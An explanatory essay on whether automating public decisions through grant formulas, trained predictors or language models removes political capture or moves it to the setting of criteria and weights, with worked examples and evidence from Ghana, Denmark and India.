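# Does automating public decisions remove political capture or move it to the setting of objectives?

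## What is political capture, and what changes when a decision is automated?

Political capture is the steering of a public decision toward a narrow group's interest and away from its proper purpose. The decision may be a grant to a district, a place on a welfare programme or a safety rule for an industry. Many governments have tried to protect such decisions by using a formula, a published rule that turns measured facts about recipients into amounts or rankings. Ghana began to share out its main grant to local governments by formula in 1994, South Africa did the same in 1997 and Kenya in 1999 (Afua Branoah Banful, *Do formula-based intergovernmental transfer mechanisms eliminate politically motivated targeting?*, International Food Policy Research Institute policy note). Governments now also use AI systems for some of these decisions. Someone still has to decide beforehand what the formula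 or system will reward, so the dispute is over whether a rule ends the contest for public money or moves it to the people who write the rule.

### Capture, favouritism and honest disagreement

Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case without a rule that fixes the answer, and it has legitimate uses. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, retells the case of an automated system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee. An official with some discretion could have seen that this answer defeated the point of the question.

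Politicians can also use that freedom for favouritism, treating some recipients better than others with equal need or merit because of their political ties or votes. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012) describes an Argentine town where a social worker kept the list for emergency food aid and the mayor's office repeatedly altered it to win votes. The political scientist Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found partisan meddling with such lists in 85 of the 127 municipalities she studied. In Mexico, by contrast, the anti-poverty programme Progresa paid 2.5 million families by a formula set out in the federal budget, and the families who received money closely matched the legal criteria.

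Stokes and colleagues derive two conditions from cases like these for what they call programmatic distribution: the criteria must be public, and they must actually determine who gets what. A clever drafter can satisfy both on paper. The American tax reform of 1986 gave special treatment to "a convention center" whose tax a state supreme court had upheld on February 8, 1985, which meant Miami's. By contrast, Singapore's national development minister openly told a news conference in 1985 that constituencies of the ruling party would come first in a housing improvement programme, because most people had supported the party. Such a criterion is favouritism even when ministers announce it, because how people voted does not show which buildings need improvement.

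Capture is broader than favouritism because the group that gains need not be a bloc of voters. *Distributive Politics Around the World* (Golden and Min 2013) reviews research on poorer democracies, some of which identifies the captors as local elites who divert goods that the state intended for the poor. Studies of regulation usually focus on capture by an industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture must offer a falsifiable model of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry sought the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

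Showing that someone gained from a regulation does not prove capture by this standard. Regulation always redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners with lobbyists is almost certain to find them, as the economist Roger Noll warned in a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote. An insider's remark is also weak evidence. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because the railroads could make use of it. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the public benefit of a policy but leaves some, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no policy or an entirely new one. A formula distorted by weak capture may therefore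 still be better than no formula.

Honest disagreement over who should benefit is different from capture. If a parliament debates whether to spend more on pensioners or on families with children, Rothstein and Teorell (2008), in *What Is Quality of Government?*, hold that there is no impartial way to settle the choice. Their norm of impartiality applies to the officials who carry out a law, who may consider only those facts about a citizen or a case that the law has specified beforehand. It rules out patronage and political favouritism but leaves parties free to fight over the content of the law. When an elected majority openly chooses a weight for reasons connected with the programme's purpose, the choice is not capture merely because some districts gain by it.

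This view is awkward for automation because a formula that runs correctly fully satisfies the norm of impartiality, and so would the clause about the convention centre. Defining the public interest as whatever the law lays down has a similar problem. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That gives a firm standard for judging an agency that strays from its law, but it doesn't help where a narrow group has shaped the law itself. In that case, one has to examine how each item got into the rule.

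### The parts of an automated decision

An automated decision begins with a purpose, the public end the programme exists to serve. Criteria are the facts the rule counts, such as population or poverty, and a criterion's weight is the share of the result it determines. Data supply each criterion's value. A threshold is the score at which the decision changes, such as from refusal to payment. Exceptions exclude some recipients from the general rule or limit its effect on them. One common exception is a floor, a minimum that applies whatever the formula yields. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's answer in a particular case. "Objective" covers what the people in charge tell the system to achieve, including its criteria, weights and limits.

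Grant formulas make most of these parts visible. Ghana's is a weighted sum of four criteria, with weights that total 100%: need, pressure on public facilities, the district's effort to raise its own revenue, and an equal base amount for every district (Brunnschweiler and Obeng, 2023, *Rewarding Allegiance*). Parliament approves the formula every year.

With a trained predictor, officials choose a target variable, the measurable outcome that developers train the system to forecast. A computer then uses past records to find the weights that forecast it best. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of university admissions. Staff traditionally argue over how much achievement, character and special circumstances should count. When they use a predictor, they argue mainly over whether future grades are the right thing to predict, and most of the remaining choices follow from the data.

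A language model, which produces text in reply to text, can take its objective as written instructions. An official might tell it to rank applications by need, give priority to rural districts and refer unusual cases to a supervisor. These instructions contain every part of an objective, although "priority" has no numerical weight.

| Part | Hand-written formula | Trained predictor | Language model with instructions |
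|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The aim in the law behind the grant | The aim for which the target variable stands in | The aim in the instructions |
| Criteria | Facts named in the formula | Facts that developers feed in | Facts named in the instructions, and anything else in the file that affects the output |
| Weights | Percentages fixed by people | Values fitted to past records | Phrases such as "give priority to", and habits left by training |
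| Data | Censuses, surveys, accounts | Past cases with known outcomes, and the new case | Training text, and the case file |
| Threshold | A cut-off for eligibility | The score at which the office acts | A condition for recommending approval |
| Exceptions | Floors, caps, exempt districts | Cases kept out of the system | Cases sent to a person |
| Override | A minister's power to change an award | A caseworker's power to set the score aside | An official's power to reject the recommendation |

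The OECD likewise says that the inputs to an AI system include both the rules and code that people write and the data from which a machine learns. The lower rows of the table matter as much as the upper ones. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that one can assess the harms of decision systems only by looking at the organisations and politics around them. For example, an official who may use the override freely can undo everything in the rows above it.

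### One budget, two sets of weights

Suppose a government uses a formula to divide 100 million among three districts. The formula has two criteria, each district's share of the country's poor people and its share of the population. District A has half of the poor but a fifth of the population, while district C has roughly a fifth of the poor and half of the population.

| District | Share of the poor | Share of the population | 70% poverty, 30% population | 30% poverty, 70% population |
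|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 41 million | 29 million |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30 million | 30 million |
| C | 20% | 50% | 29 million | 41 million |

With the weight on poverty at 70%, A receives 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 million. Reversing the weights moves 12 million from A to C, though both versions apply a single rule to everyone and no official has given any district special treatment. If *w* is the weight on poverty, A receives 20 + 30*w* million and C receives 50 − 30*w* million, so each ten-point increase in the weight moves 3 million from C to A. B receives 30 million under any weights, so its mayor has nothing to gain by arguing over them.

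Other parts of the rule can also change the allocation. If a new survey moves ten points of the poverty share from A to C, the first formula gives A 34 million and C 36 million, with no change in the weights. A floor of 33 million per district would even out the original result to 34, 33 and 33 million.

Whether the first version is generous to A depends on the purpose of the grant. If the country has a million people, 100,000 of them poor, A receives 205 per resident and C only 58, but per poor resident A receives 820 and C receives 1,450. The mayors of A and C can each quote a true figure to show that the formula short-changes them, and an outsider can't tell from the arithmetic which one to believe. If the money is for poor relief, and politicians from C pressed in private for the second version, there is the beginning of a case for capture. If it pays for services that every resident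 uses, the second version may simply fit the purpose better.

### Two hypotheses and how to test them

One hypothesis is that automation removes capture. According to Banful, the prevailing presumption about formula grants is that using economic and welfare variables to fix the amounts removes the arbitrariness that allowed political targeting. Another hypothesis is that automation moves capture to the setting of the objective. *Formula-based Grants as Pork Barrel Politics* (Etzerodt and Mau Pedersen, 2024) argues that this happens with grants to Danish municipalities, because central policymakers influence the design of the formula and can aim it at particular places.

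Both may be partly true. Suppose C is the government's stronghold, and ministers with full discretion used to give it 50 million and A and B 25 million each. Parliament then adopts the formula that gives more weight to population. C now receives 41 million, 9 million less than before but 12 million more than it would receive under the formula that gives more weight to poverty. Someone who considers the poverty-weighted division fair would conclude that the adopted formula removed 9 million of C's unfair gain and wrote the other 12 million into law. How much of such a gain a formula removes probably depends on the criteria available, since a formula can favour a place only through some measurable fact that sets it apart. Etzerodt and Mau Pedersen found that the new Danish grants that were easy for policymakers to target were associated with areas where the incumbent and its supporters were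 strong. They found no robust relationship for the grants that were hard to target.

If automation removes political capture, political variables should stop explaining what districts receive once researchers control for need, and revisions of the formula should follow changes in need or purpose. If capture moves to the setting of objectives, case-by-case favours should also end, but politically useful districts should gain when politicians rewrite criteria, weights or floors, perhaps with an election in mind. If both hypotheses are partly right, the political advantage should shrink but not disappear.

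A researcher who controls for a formula's own criteria can miss a political tilt in its weights. In the three-district example, poverty and population fully determine the allocations, so controlling for them will show no political effect under either set of weights. To detect a tilted formula, the researcher needs a benchmark from outside it, such as an independent measure of need or the previous year's weights. Golden and Min raise the same problem with research on favouritism in general, noting that many studies never specify a neutral distribution, which makes it hard to tell how much favouritism there is.

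The usual political variables come from two theories of how politicians seek votes. Swing-voter targeting means sending money to places where the vote is close. In the standard model, by Avinash Dixit and John Londregan, voters switch parties when the benefit offered outweighs their attachment to their own party. Weakly attached voters therefore cost the least to win, and poor voters cost less than rich ones. Core-voter targeting means sending money to places that already support the government. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that politicians dislike risk and so prefer loyal areas, where spending wins votes most reliably.

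Researchers test whether governments target swing voters by asking whether districts with narrow margins receive more than their need explains, and they test whether governments reward supporters by asking the same about districts with a high vote for the government. Studies have found both patterns. In 1998 the Swedish government awarded discretionary grants to 42 of the 115 municipalities that applied, and applicants with more swing voters did better. In Albania, block grants rose with the president's share of the previous vote. Kang, in *Presidential pork barrel politics with polarized voters*, calls the American evidence for swing-voter targeting inconclusive.

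A sharper design uses close elections. Districts that the ruling party barely won should resemble districts that it barely lost, so a difference in grants between the two groups probably comes from political alignment. Brunnschweiler and Obeng applied this method to Ghana for 1994–2018 and found that aligned districts received less, which they interpreted as an effort to win over swing voters in opposition seats. That interpretation is plausible, but the districts being compared were all closely contested, so the method isolates the effect of alignment better than the effect of a close vote.

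Vote-based tests have other weaknesses. Most use results for whole districts, although the theories concern individual voters. In 2004 the Republicans put a lot of resources into Ohio, a swing state, but by most accounts used them to mobilise their own base, which statewide results would not show. This problem matters less for formula grants, where the district is the recipient. Publication bias matters more. Golden and Min suspect that scholars choose cases that already show signs of political distortion, and that journals prefer positive results. A researcher who counts either a swing or a core pattern as proof of favouritism also has two chances of finding it.

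A null result does not rule out capture. David Samuels found no evidence that spending on local construction projects helped Brazilian deputies win re-election, whereas campaign spending did. He argued that deputies benefited mainly through campaign contributions from the contractors to whom they steered projects. A test based on vote margins can easily miss such an exchange.

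## Why would lobbying move from decisions to rules?

When a scoring rule replaces an official's judgement, a contractor who used to win business by cultivating that official can stop lobbying and compete on merit, or lobby whoever writes the rule. Theories of legislatures, agencies and auctions suggest that much of the effort will go into the rule. Some constitutional theorists are more hopeful, because people have less reason to bend a rule when they can't tell whom it will favour.

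### Rules as another route to the same result

Suppose three districts, A, B and C, divide 100 million by majority vote, and A and B agree to take 50 million each. C can offer B 60 million and keep 40 million, and the two outvote A. A can then offer C an even split, which both prefer, and B can break up that pair in turn. Some majority can always do better, so the districts' preferences alone never settle the division. Starting from this problem with majority voting, the political scientist William Riker (1980) concluded in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* that a stable balance of tastes exists rarely, if at all, and that political scientists should study institutions instead. He thought institutions were not entirely stable either, and called them "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants".

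Rules are unstable because people choose them, just as they choose policies. *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011), a blog post about the uprising in Egypt, quotes Riker's description of rules as "just more alternatives in the policy space". He expected people who keep losing under a set of rules to try to change them, often successfully. Western Australia, for example, pushed for a change before Australia altered its rule for sharing tax revenue among the states. Anyone who can foresee a rule's effects therefore has as much reason to fight over the rule as over the result.

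In the example of the three districts with a poverty-and-population formula, changing the weights moves money between A and C but leaves B's grant unchanged. If the districts vote on the weights, B has the deciding vote but no stake in the result, and C could probably win that vote by promising a new road. The formula has ended bargaining over the annual grants, but bargaining over the weights may be just as political.

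Riker thought that instability in rules would probably take longer to appear than instability in tastes. Evaluators who study only a formula's first few years could therefore find no favouritism because the losers had not yet organised, and wrongly conclude that the formula had ended the contest when it had only paused.

But rules often last for decades, which the argument about losers doesn't explain by itself. Changing a rule may require more than a simple majority, and the people it favours can retaliate against those who challenge it and fail. If nobody can agree on a replacement, the existing rule usually stays in force, whereas an annual grant needs a new decision every year. A rule is therefore harder to win than a grant, but more valuable to whoever wins it.

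### How a coalition protects its bargain

A majority that has passed a law still has to worry about how officials will carry it out. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that legislators use administrative procedure to keep an agency close to the bargain behind the law without constantly watching it. If legislators can state the outcome they agreed on, the best method is to write it into the law in detail, as a grant formula does. If the right policy depends on facts that nobody yet knows, they can choose procedures that give influence to the groups they want to protect.

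The burden of proof is one such procedure. McCubbins and colleagues give the example that a company must prove a drug safe before selling it, but a regulator must prove a chemical dangerous before banning it. Doubtful evidence therefore keeps a drug off the market but leaves a chemical on sale. An agency's budget has a similar effect, since an agency that can pay for its own research depends less on information from well-organised industries. McCubbins and colleagues expect legislators to "stack the deck" in favour of their own constituents. They also expect policy to change with the favoured groups' wishes, without a new law.

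Much of this is ordinary democratic politics rather than capture, and the theory doesn't distinguish a broad coalition with a public purpose from a narrow group with a private one. It does show that a procedure can be neutrally worded and still be designed to favor particular groups.

The same theory suggests why a bias in a formula is hard to remove. Changing American law normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree. If an agency drifts from the original bargain to a policy that any of them prefers, that one can block attempts to restore the bargain. So a lobby may need only one well-placed ally to keep a favourable weight in a formula, even if it needed a majority to get the weight adopted.

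Evidence on how well legislators can stack the deck is more mixed than the theory suggests. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Steven Balla examined a reform of how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays physicians. The agency invited comments on its proposed rules, as the law required. Balla found that it responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to help, the opposite of what the theory predicts. He concluded that some procedures do not work as instruments of political control, not that Congress lacked influence over the agency. The result fits Riker's expectation about losers fairly well, but it suggests that a coalition cannot reliably decide in advance who will have influence.

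### How a buyer can favour a bidder through the weights

Public purchasing shows more clearly how someone can build a favour into a scoring rule. In *Auction Design and Favoritism*, Laffont and Tirole (1989) point out that an agency often designs an auction on behalf of a government or the public and may favour one bidder, whereas economists had usually assumed that the designer wants the best deal. The agency can help its preferred bidder by weighting price, quality and other attributes in that bidder's favour, or by misreporting attributes that only the agency can judge.

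Their example is electricity. After a 1978 federal law, many American states made utilities invite competitive bids from small independent power producers. Each utility published a scoring system with fixed weights before the bids came in. Virginia Power gave economic factors a weight of 70%, while Boston Edison gave price 25% and put some further weight on closely related financial factors. Utilities also scored matters of judgement, such as a bidder's risk of bankruptcy. New York State Electric and Gas used the scores only to draw up a shortlist, then chose from it by judgement.

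The weights can matter a lot. Suppose one producer's bid scores 90 on price and 50 on everything else, and a rival's scores 60 and 80.

| Weight on price | Cheaper producer | Rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 66 | Cheaper producer |
| 25% | 60 | 75 | Rival |

A utility that knows roughly what each bidder will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weight, and then apply the published scores honestly. The different weights at the two real utilities are not evidence that either did this, because the best weights depend on local conditions. A utility understands those conditions better than its regulator does, so the regulator would find it difficult to prove favouritism.

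Laffont and Tirole model the problem with two firms, one of which may be cheaper and the other better. With full information and an honest agency, the government should choose the better firm when its quality advantage, Δ*S*, is larger than (1 + λ)Δβ, where Δβ is the difference in cost and λ is the extra burden on society from raising each unit of tax. If the better firm costs 10 million more and λ is 0.3, its quality advantage must be worth more than 13 million.

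Now suppose that the agency can take bribes and the government can't verify its reports on quality. In the main version of the model, the government's best response is to ignore quality and treat the firms identically, even when the agency knows that one is better. The government can do better if reports come with evidence it can check, in which case the agency can hide evidence but can't invent it. For example, when the agency can collude only with a domestic firm, the government should favour the foreign firm at equal cost unless the agency produces evidence for the domestic one.

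The model deals with hidden quality, and a footnote says only that the same principles seem to apply to the choice of weights. The model also assumes that the government overseeing the agency wants the best result for society. Taking discretion away from the agency is a sensible remedy under that assumption, but it offers no protection if the government itself is captured. Somebody must then set the weights centrally, and a lobby that can reach ministers may find it easier to influence that choice than to deal with dozens of agencies.

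### Why uncertainty can protect a rule

The more hopeful argument starts from the fact that people often choose a rule before they know how it will affect them. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, traces the argument to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, and to later work by Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Rawls removes people's knowledge of their own characteristics so that they can't rig the rules, while Buchanan relies on their uncertainty about future circumstances (Liberty Fund, *Liberty Matters*, 2013).

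An essay on the economics website Econlib describes Buchanan's usual example, the rules on liability for accidents. People know a lot about themselves, but hardly anyone knows whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one. So they can come close to agreeing on a fair liability rule while thinking only of their own interests, without pretending to know less than they do.

Suppose district C's politicians must choose now between a poverty weight of 70% and one of 30% for a grant formula that will start after the next census. With probability *p*, C will still be populous and relatively well off, and the lower weight will bring it 12 million more a year. Otherwise C and A will have changed places, and the lower weight will cost C 12 million a year. C's expected annual gain from the lower weight is therefore 12*p* − 12(1 − *p*) = 12(2*p* − 1) million. This is 12 million if C is certain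 to stay as it is, 6 million at *p* = 0.75, and zero at *p* = 0.5, when C's politicians might as well choose the weight that suits the purpose of the grant.

Real districts rarely face odds close to even. A populous district will probably still be populous in ten years, and a mountainous one will certainly still be mountainous. The tax clause written for Miami's convention centre involved no uncertainty. Uncertainty protects a rule only if the rule is general, and drafters who want to favour someone will avoid general rules where they can.

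Brennan and Buchanan (1985) recognised this difficulty in the preface to *The Reason of Rules*, where they mentioned clever strategists who manipulate existing rules to their own advantage and asked how reform can "surmount identifiable self-interest". They offered no guarantee that it can, only faith in reasoned argument. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, which discusses the book, accepts that uncertainty makes agreement on rules much easier but leaves open whether it makes unanimity realistic.

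Vermeule asks how actual constitutions create uncertainty for working politicians. A constitution can require laws to be general and apply only to the future, make decisions last, or delay when they take effect. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, postpones any change in legislators' pay until after the next House election. A member who votes for a pay rise may no longer be in office to receive it, although one with a safe seat can be fairly confident of doing so.

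Such rules have drawbacks. Decision-makers who can't see who will gain may also lack information they need to decide well. Vermeule puts more emphasis on motivation, because removing self-interest can leave officials with little reason to act at all. With a grant formula, for example, nobody may bother to update an old weight after the need it reflected has disappeared.

### What a lasting rule is worth to a lobby

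Some simple arithmetic helps to compare the two arguments. Suppose a lobby would gain 10 million a year from a favourable outcome, and values money a year from now at 95% of its value today. A campaign that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 million if the outcome is a single year's grant. If the campaign has the same effect on a rule that lasts ten years, its value is

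2 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹) ≈ 2 × 8.03 ≈ 16 million.

The lobby should therefore be willing to spend up to eight times as much on the rule. Raising its chance of winning the rule by 2.5 percentage points would be worth as much as raising its chance of winning one year's grant by 20 points.

That calculation assumes that the rule stays equally favourable for ten years. Suppose the expected advantage shrinks by 30% a year, because incomes change, people move and other districts come to meet the same criteria. Each year is then worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 times the year before, and the campaign is worth about 5.9 million. This is still almost three times the value of a single decision, but the later years add little. Even if the rule lasted for ever, the campaign would be worth only about 6 million, compared with 40 million if the advantage stayed constant.

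Making a rule last longer raises its value to the districts it favors, but also makes it harder to predict which districts those will be. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what the rule measures. A district's advantage from a criterion such as land area would barely shrink over time, while its advantage from last year's unemployment rate might disappear within a few years. The 30% figure is only an illustration, but a researcher could estimate the real one by checking how closely districts' current scores predict their scores several years later.

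Comparing one campaign for a rule with one campaign for a grant also makes the rule look somewhat more attractive to a lobby than it is, since the lobby can ask for another grant every year. A lobby can also campaign repeatedly over a rule that the government revises often. The table keeps the 30% shrinkage and assumes that the lobby campaigns at every revision, spending 1 million and fully restoring its advantage each time. Values are in millions at the start of the ten years.

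| Years between revisions | Value of one campaign | Value of all campaigns over ten years | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 13.7 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

A lobby with these costs would do best with a revision every two years. The rule then lasts long enough for the lobby to recover the cost of its campaign, and the next revision comes before much of the advantage has gone. With annual revisions, the formula is worth the same to the lobby as a discretionary annual grant, if both are equally easy to influence. The uncertainty that protects a lasting constitutional rule therefore gives little protection to a formula renewed every year, like Ghana's.

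### Whether the losers notice

Changing a formula tends to create opposition, which the argument so far has left out. When the budget is fixed, the other districts lose whatever one district gains from new weights, and each mayor can calculate the loss as soon as the new formula is public. By contrast, the mayor of a district that fails to get a discretionary grant may never find out whether it came close.

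McCubbins and colleagues explain how procedure lets politicians rely on affected groups as "fire alarms" instead of monitoring everything themselves. In formal American rule-making, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing and explain on the record why it rejected the alternatives. These steps take long enough for groups that would lose from the change to alert their representatives before it becomes the new status quo.

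Suppose that opposition reduces the effect of the lobby's campaign from 20 points to 5. With a constant advantage, a ten-year rule is then worth 4 million to the lobby, more than the 2 million from an unopposed campaign for one grant. With the shrinking advantage, the rule is worth only about 1.5 million, and the lobby would do better to pursue the grant. In this example, publicity makes a lasting rule less attractive than a grant only when combined with uncertainty.

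Whether losers organise also depends on how many of them share the loss. If a single district bears the whole 16 million, it has a strong reason to fight. If a hundred districts bear it equally, each loses 160,000, and none would pay 1 million for its own campaign. They could share the cost, but each would prefer that the others paid. A small tilt at the expense of many places may well survive, even in a public formula that anyone can check.

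### Where relocation should be strongest

If these arguments are right, lobbying should shift to rules most where the winners are predictable. Politically useful districts should gain more from weights on stable characteristics, such as area or remoteness, than from weights on volatile ones, and most from exceptions that describe only one or two places. The Danish finding that political strength was associated with easily targeted grants fits this, though ease of targeting and stability are different properties. If political gains were just as large under criteria that nobody could forecast, the explanation based on foresight would be wrong.

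Lobbying should also shift more towards the rule where few people set it. A lobby that has to persuade one minister can probably gain its 20 points more easily than one that has to persuade two chambers with different constituencies. According to Vermeule, James Madison thought it impracticable to suppress self-interest at its source and preferred to divide decisions among officials whose interests conflict. This prediction is about getting a favour into a rule. Having many vetoes may also make the favour harder to remove, so researchers should study separately how such provisions enter and how long they survive.

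Frequent revision should also help the lobby, because the lobby can tailor each new version to current conditions. *Public markets tailored for the cartel*, a later theoretical study of procurement, describes an extreme case in which firms in a cartel take turns winning contracts, and the selection criteria for each contract are fitted to the firm whose turn it is. This would be very difficult if the criteria stayed the same for ten years. With grants, politically useful districts should gain at each revision and then slowly lose ground until the next one. Where revisions are rare, the bias is more likely to date from the original drafting, and a study of later changes would miss it.

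Revisions that are hard to observe should have a similar effect, since they keep the losers from organising. A new definition of "rural" in a technical annex may shift as much money as a change in the headline weights, but far fewer mayors will read it. If lobbying's move to rules depends on hiding the changes, the political gains from revising annexes and definitions should be larger than those from revising weights that parliament debates. The gains should also shrink when governments publish each district's allocation under the old and new versions.

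These claims are harder to test than claims of favouritism in individual decisions. Laffont and Tirole note that when an agency runs many independent auctions and can collude with only one type of bidder, its overall record can expose the collusion. The European Community used a similar method when it required governments to publish the share of contracts that went to domestic firms. If a minister awards 500 grants, a researcher has 500 decisions to compare. A committee that revises a formula once in five years makes only one choice of weights in that time, so a researcher may need data from several countries or several decades to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

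## Have formulas reduced favouritism?

If lobbying moves to the rules, favours in individual decisions should become rarer. India is a good place to test this because its national government pays the same states through several channels, and politicians control some of those channels much more closely than others. The states depend heavily on this money. Singh and Vasishtha (2004) report in *Some Patterns in Center-State Fiscal Transfers in India* that the states raised about 38% of government revenue in 2002–03 but did about 58% of the spending, with national transfers covering the difference.

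### Independent and political transfers in India

India's constitution provides for a Finance Commission, which the president appoints about every five years. The commission recommends what share of national taxes the states should receive, a formula for dividing it among them, and extra grants for states in need. Governments have accepted nearly all its recommendations. A separate Planning Commission used to distribute money for development plans, and national ministries fund their own schemes.

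Khemani (2003), in *Partisan Politics and Intergovernmental Transfers in India*, compared transfers set by an independent commission with transfers set by political bodies between 1972 and 1995. The political transfers usually gave more to states run by the national ruling party, and to states that were important for winning it seats in the national parliament. The commission's transfers instead gave more to states run by other parties. Khemani concluded that constitutional rules limit how much partisan politics can affect what a state receives.

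The design is strong because it compares the two kinds of transfer across the same states, years and governments. A característica of a state that raises both kinds can't explain why one rises with political alliance and the other falls, but one that affects them differently could. Rajaraman (2008) reports in *The Political Economy of the Indian Fiscal Federation* that an earlier study found a state with 10% higher output received about 2.6% less from the constitutional transfers in 1998–99, whereas the other transfers did not favour poorer states. If allied states were richer, some of Khemani's contrast would appear without any favouritism, so the result depends on how well the comparison controls for need. The Congress party also governed nationally for most of the period, so "allied" usually meant "run by Congress", and lasting differences between Congress states and others could be mistaken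 for an effect of alliance.

Evidence on the ministries' own schemes, where politicians had the most discretion, supports the political explanation. *Electoral goals and center-state transfers* (Arulampalam, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2008) studies grants from these schemes to 14 states from 1974–75 to 1996–97. It estimates that a state that was both allied with the national government and closely contested received 16% more than a state that was neither. This compares the two extremes, so the typical distortion was presumably smaller.

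Their model explains why alliance should matter to a government that only wants votes. Suppose a grant of size *g* creates goodwill *U*(*g*) among a state's voters. If the same party governs the state and the country, it receives all the goodwill. If a rival governs the state, the national party receives only a share θ, because voters can't tell who paid, and the rival receives the rest. The national party's net gain is then

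θ*U*(*g*) − (1 − θ)*U*(*g*) = (2θ − 1)*U*(*g*).

When voters give the national party 70% of the credit for a grant, a grant to a rival's state is worth 40% as much to the party as a grant to an ally's. At 50% the grant to the rival's state is worth nothing to the party, and below that it helps the rival. These gains and losses are larger in closely contested states, so a national government that gets little of the credit would be expected to give very little to contested states run by rivals.

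Ministers can raise θ by putting the prime minister's name on a scheme, as India's government has done with many welfare programmes since 2014. In the model, as θ approaches 1, the party has less reason to favour allied states but as much reason as ever to favour contested ones. A study of alliance alone would therefore show a decline in favouritism, even though ministers were still dividing the money with votes in mind.

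### Was it the formula or the commission?

Khemani's result is often the best evidence offered for rules, but the political transfers it examined were only partly discretionary. They came through the Planning Commission, and since 1969 a formula had governed much of that money too. The two formulas differed in who wrote them. The National Development Council, which agreed the plan formula, consists of the prime minister, the national cabinet, the states' chief ministers and the members of the Planning Commission.

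| Who decides | By formula | Case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | States' shares of national taxes | Some grants to states in need |
| Politicians | Main plan assistance after 1969 | Ministries' own schemes |

Comparing the two cells in the bottom row would isolate the effect of a formula, and comparing the two in the left-hand column would isolate the effect of independence. Khemani's comparison is closer to the second, which suggests that the commission's independence accounts for much of the difference. The title of the version published in 2007, *Does delegation of fiscal policy to an independent agency make a difference?*, also emphasises independence.

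However, Rajaraman points out that part of the plan money was not divided among the states by formula, which left what she calls a bargaining margin. The formula itself also left some room for argument. In the version that Singh and Vasishtha describe, major states received 60% of their money by population, 25% by income per head, 7.5% for good fiscal management and 7.5% for "special problems". A chief minister can presumably argue that almost any state has special problems, whereas population is hard to dispute. Some of the favouritism that Khemani found may therefore have come from the parts of plan funding where no real formula applied. If so, the formula deserves more of the credit than the first reading suggests.

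Timing is another possible explanation. The Finance Commission's awards last about five years, while control of the national government changed in 1977, 1980, 1989 and 1991. Even if a commission had wanted to help the ruling party's allies, some of the money would have gone to states that were no longer allies, or to allies of a government that had since fallen. Singh and Vasishtha allow for this by measuring each state's political position in the year the relevant commission made its decision. Using data from 1983–84 to 1992–93, they found that states with more bargaining power seemed to receive more per head, and that Planning Commission transfers varied more over time. They describe their analysis as illustrative, and it covers too few states (14) and years to be conclusive.

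None of these explanations fully accounts for the direction of Khemani's result. If the commission had ignored politics, its transfers should have been unrelated to alliance once need was taken into account. Its members may have deliberately compensated states that politicians had treated badly, but the same result could also have arisen without that intention. The commission recommends grants to states whose revenues fall short of their spending, and a state that receives less from ministers is likely to have a larger shortfall. If so, the commission undid some of the ministers' favouritism by applying its usual method, and the ministers' favours were worth less to their allies than they appeared.

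The commission's actual independence also matters. In *The Rise and Resilience of Fiscal Transfers Amidst Party System Change*, Rai and Vaishnav (2023) note that its staff are mostly civil servants whose careers the government of the day can influence. They nevertheless find that the commission held up well after 2014, when the Bharatiya Janata Party won a national majority and centralised power in other ways. On the commission's recommendation, the states' share of the national government's gross tax revenue rose from 27.1% in 2014–15 to 34.8% the next year. But all states have a common interest in defending the total they receive, so this is weaker evidence about whether a commission could resist pressure to favour one state over another.

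### Money outside the rule

A rule can end favouritism in the money it covers while politicians use other money to distribute favours. Khemani (2002), in *Federal Politics and Budget Deficits*, found that states run by the national ruling party had higher deficits, financed almost entirely by extra loans. The national government controls how much the states may borrow, and Rajaraman observes that it had never disclosed how it set the limits or divided them among the states. A loan is a smaller favour than a grant because the state is supposed to repay it. But in the 2000s the Finance Commission recommended writing off much of the debt that states owed to the centre, provided they improved their finances, so some of the loans may have become close to grants.

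The government can also shrink the pool of money that the formula divides. India's states have no claim on certain surcharges and special-purpose levies (cesses). When tax revenue weakened in 2019–20, the national government raised these levies, especially on petroleum products, and the states' share of gross tax revenue fell from 38.4% to 34%, although the formula for dividing that share among them did not change.

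The figures that Rai and Vaishnav collect make it possible to follow the balance between the two kinds of money.

| Share of gross national tax revenue | 2015–16 | 2018–19 | 2023–24 (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax shares and Finance Commission grants | 40.6% | 43.1% | 36.9% |
| Other transfers | 16.7% | 17.1% | 21.0% |

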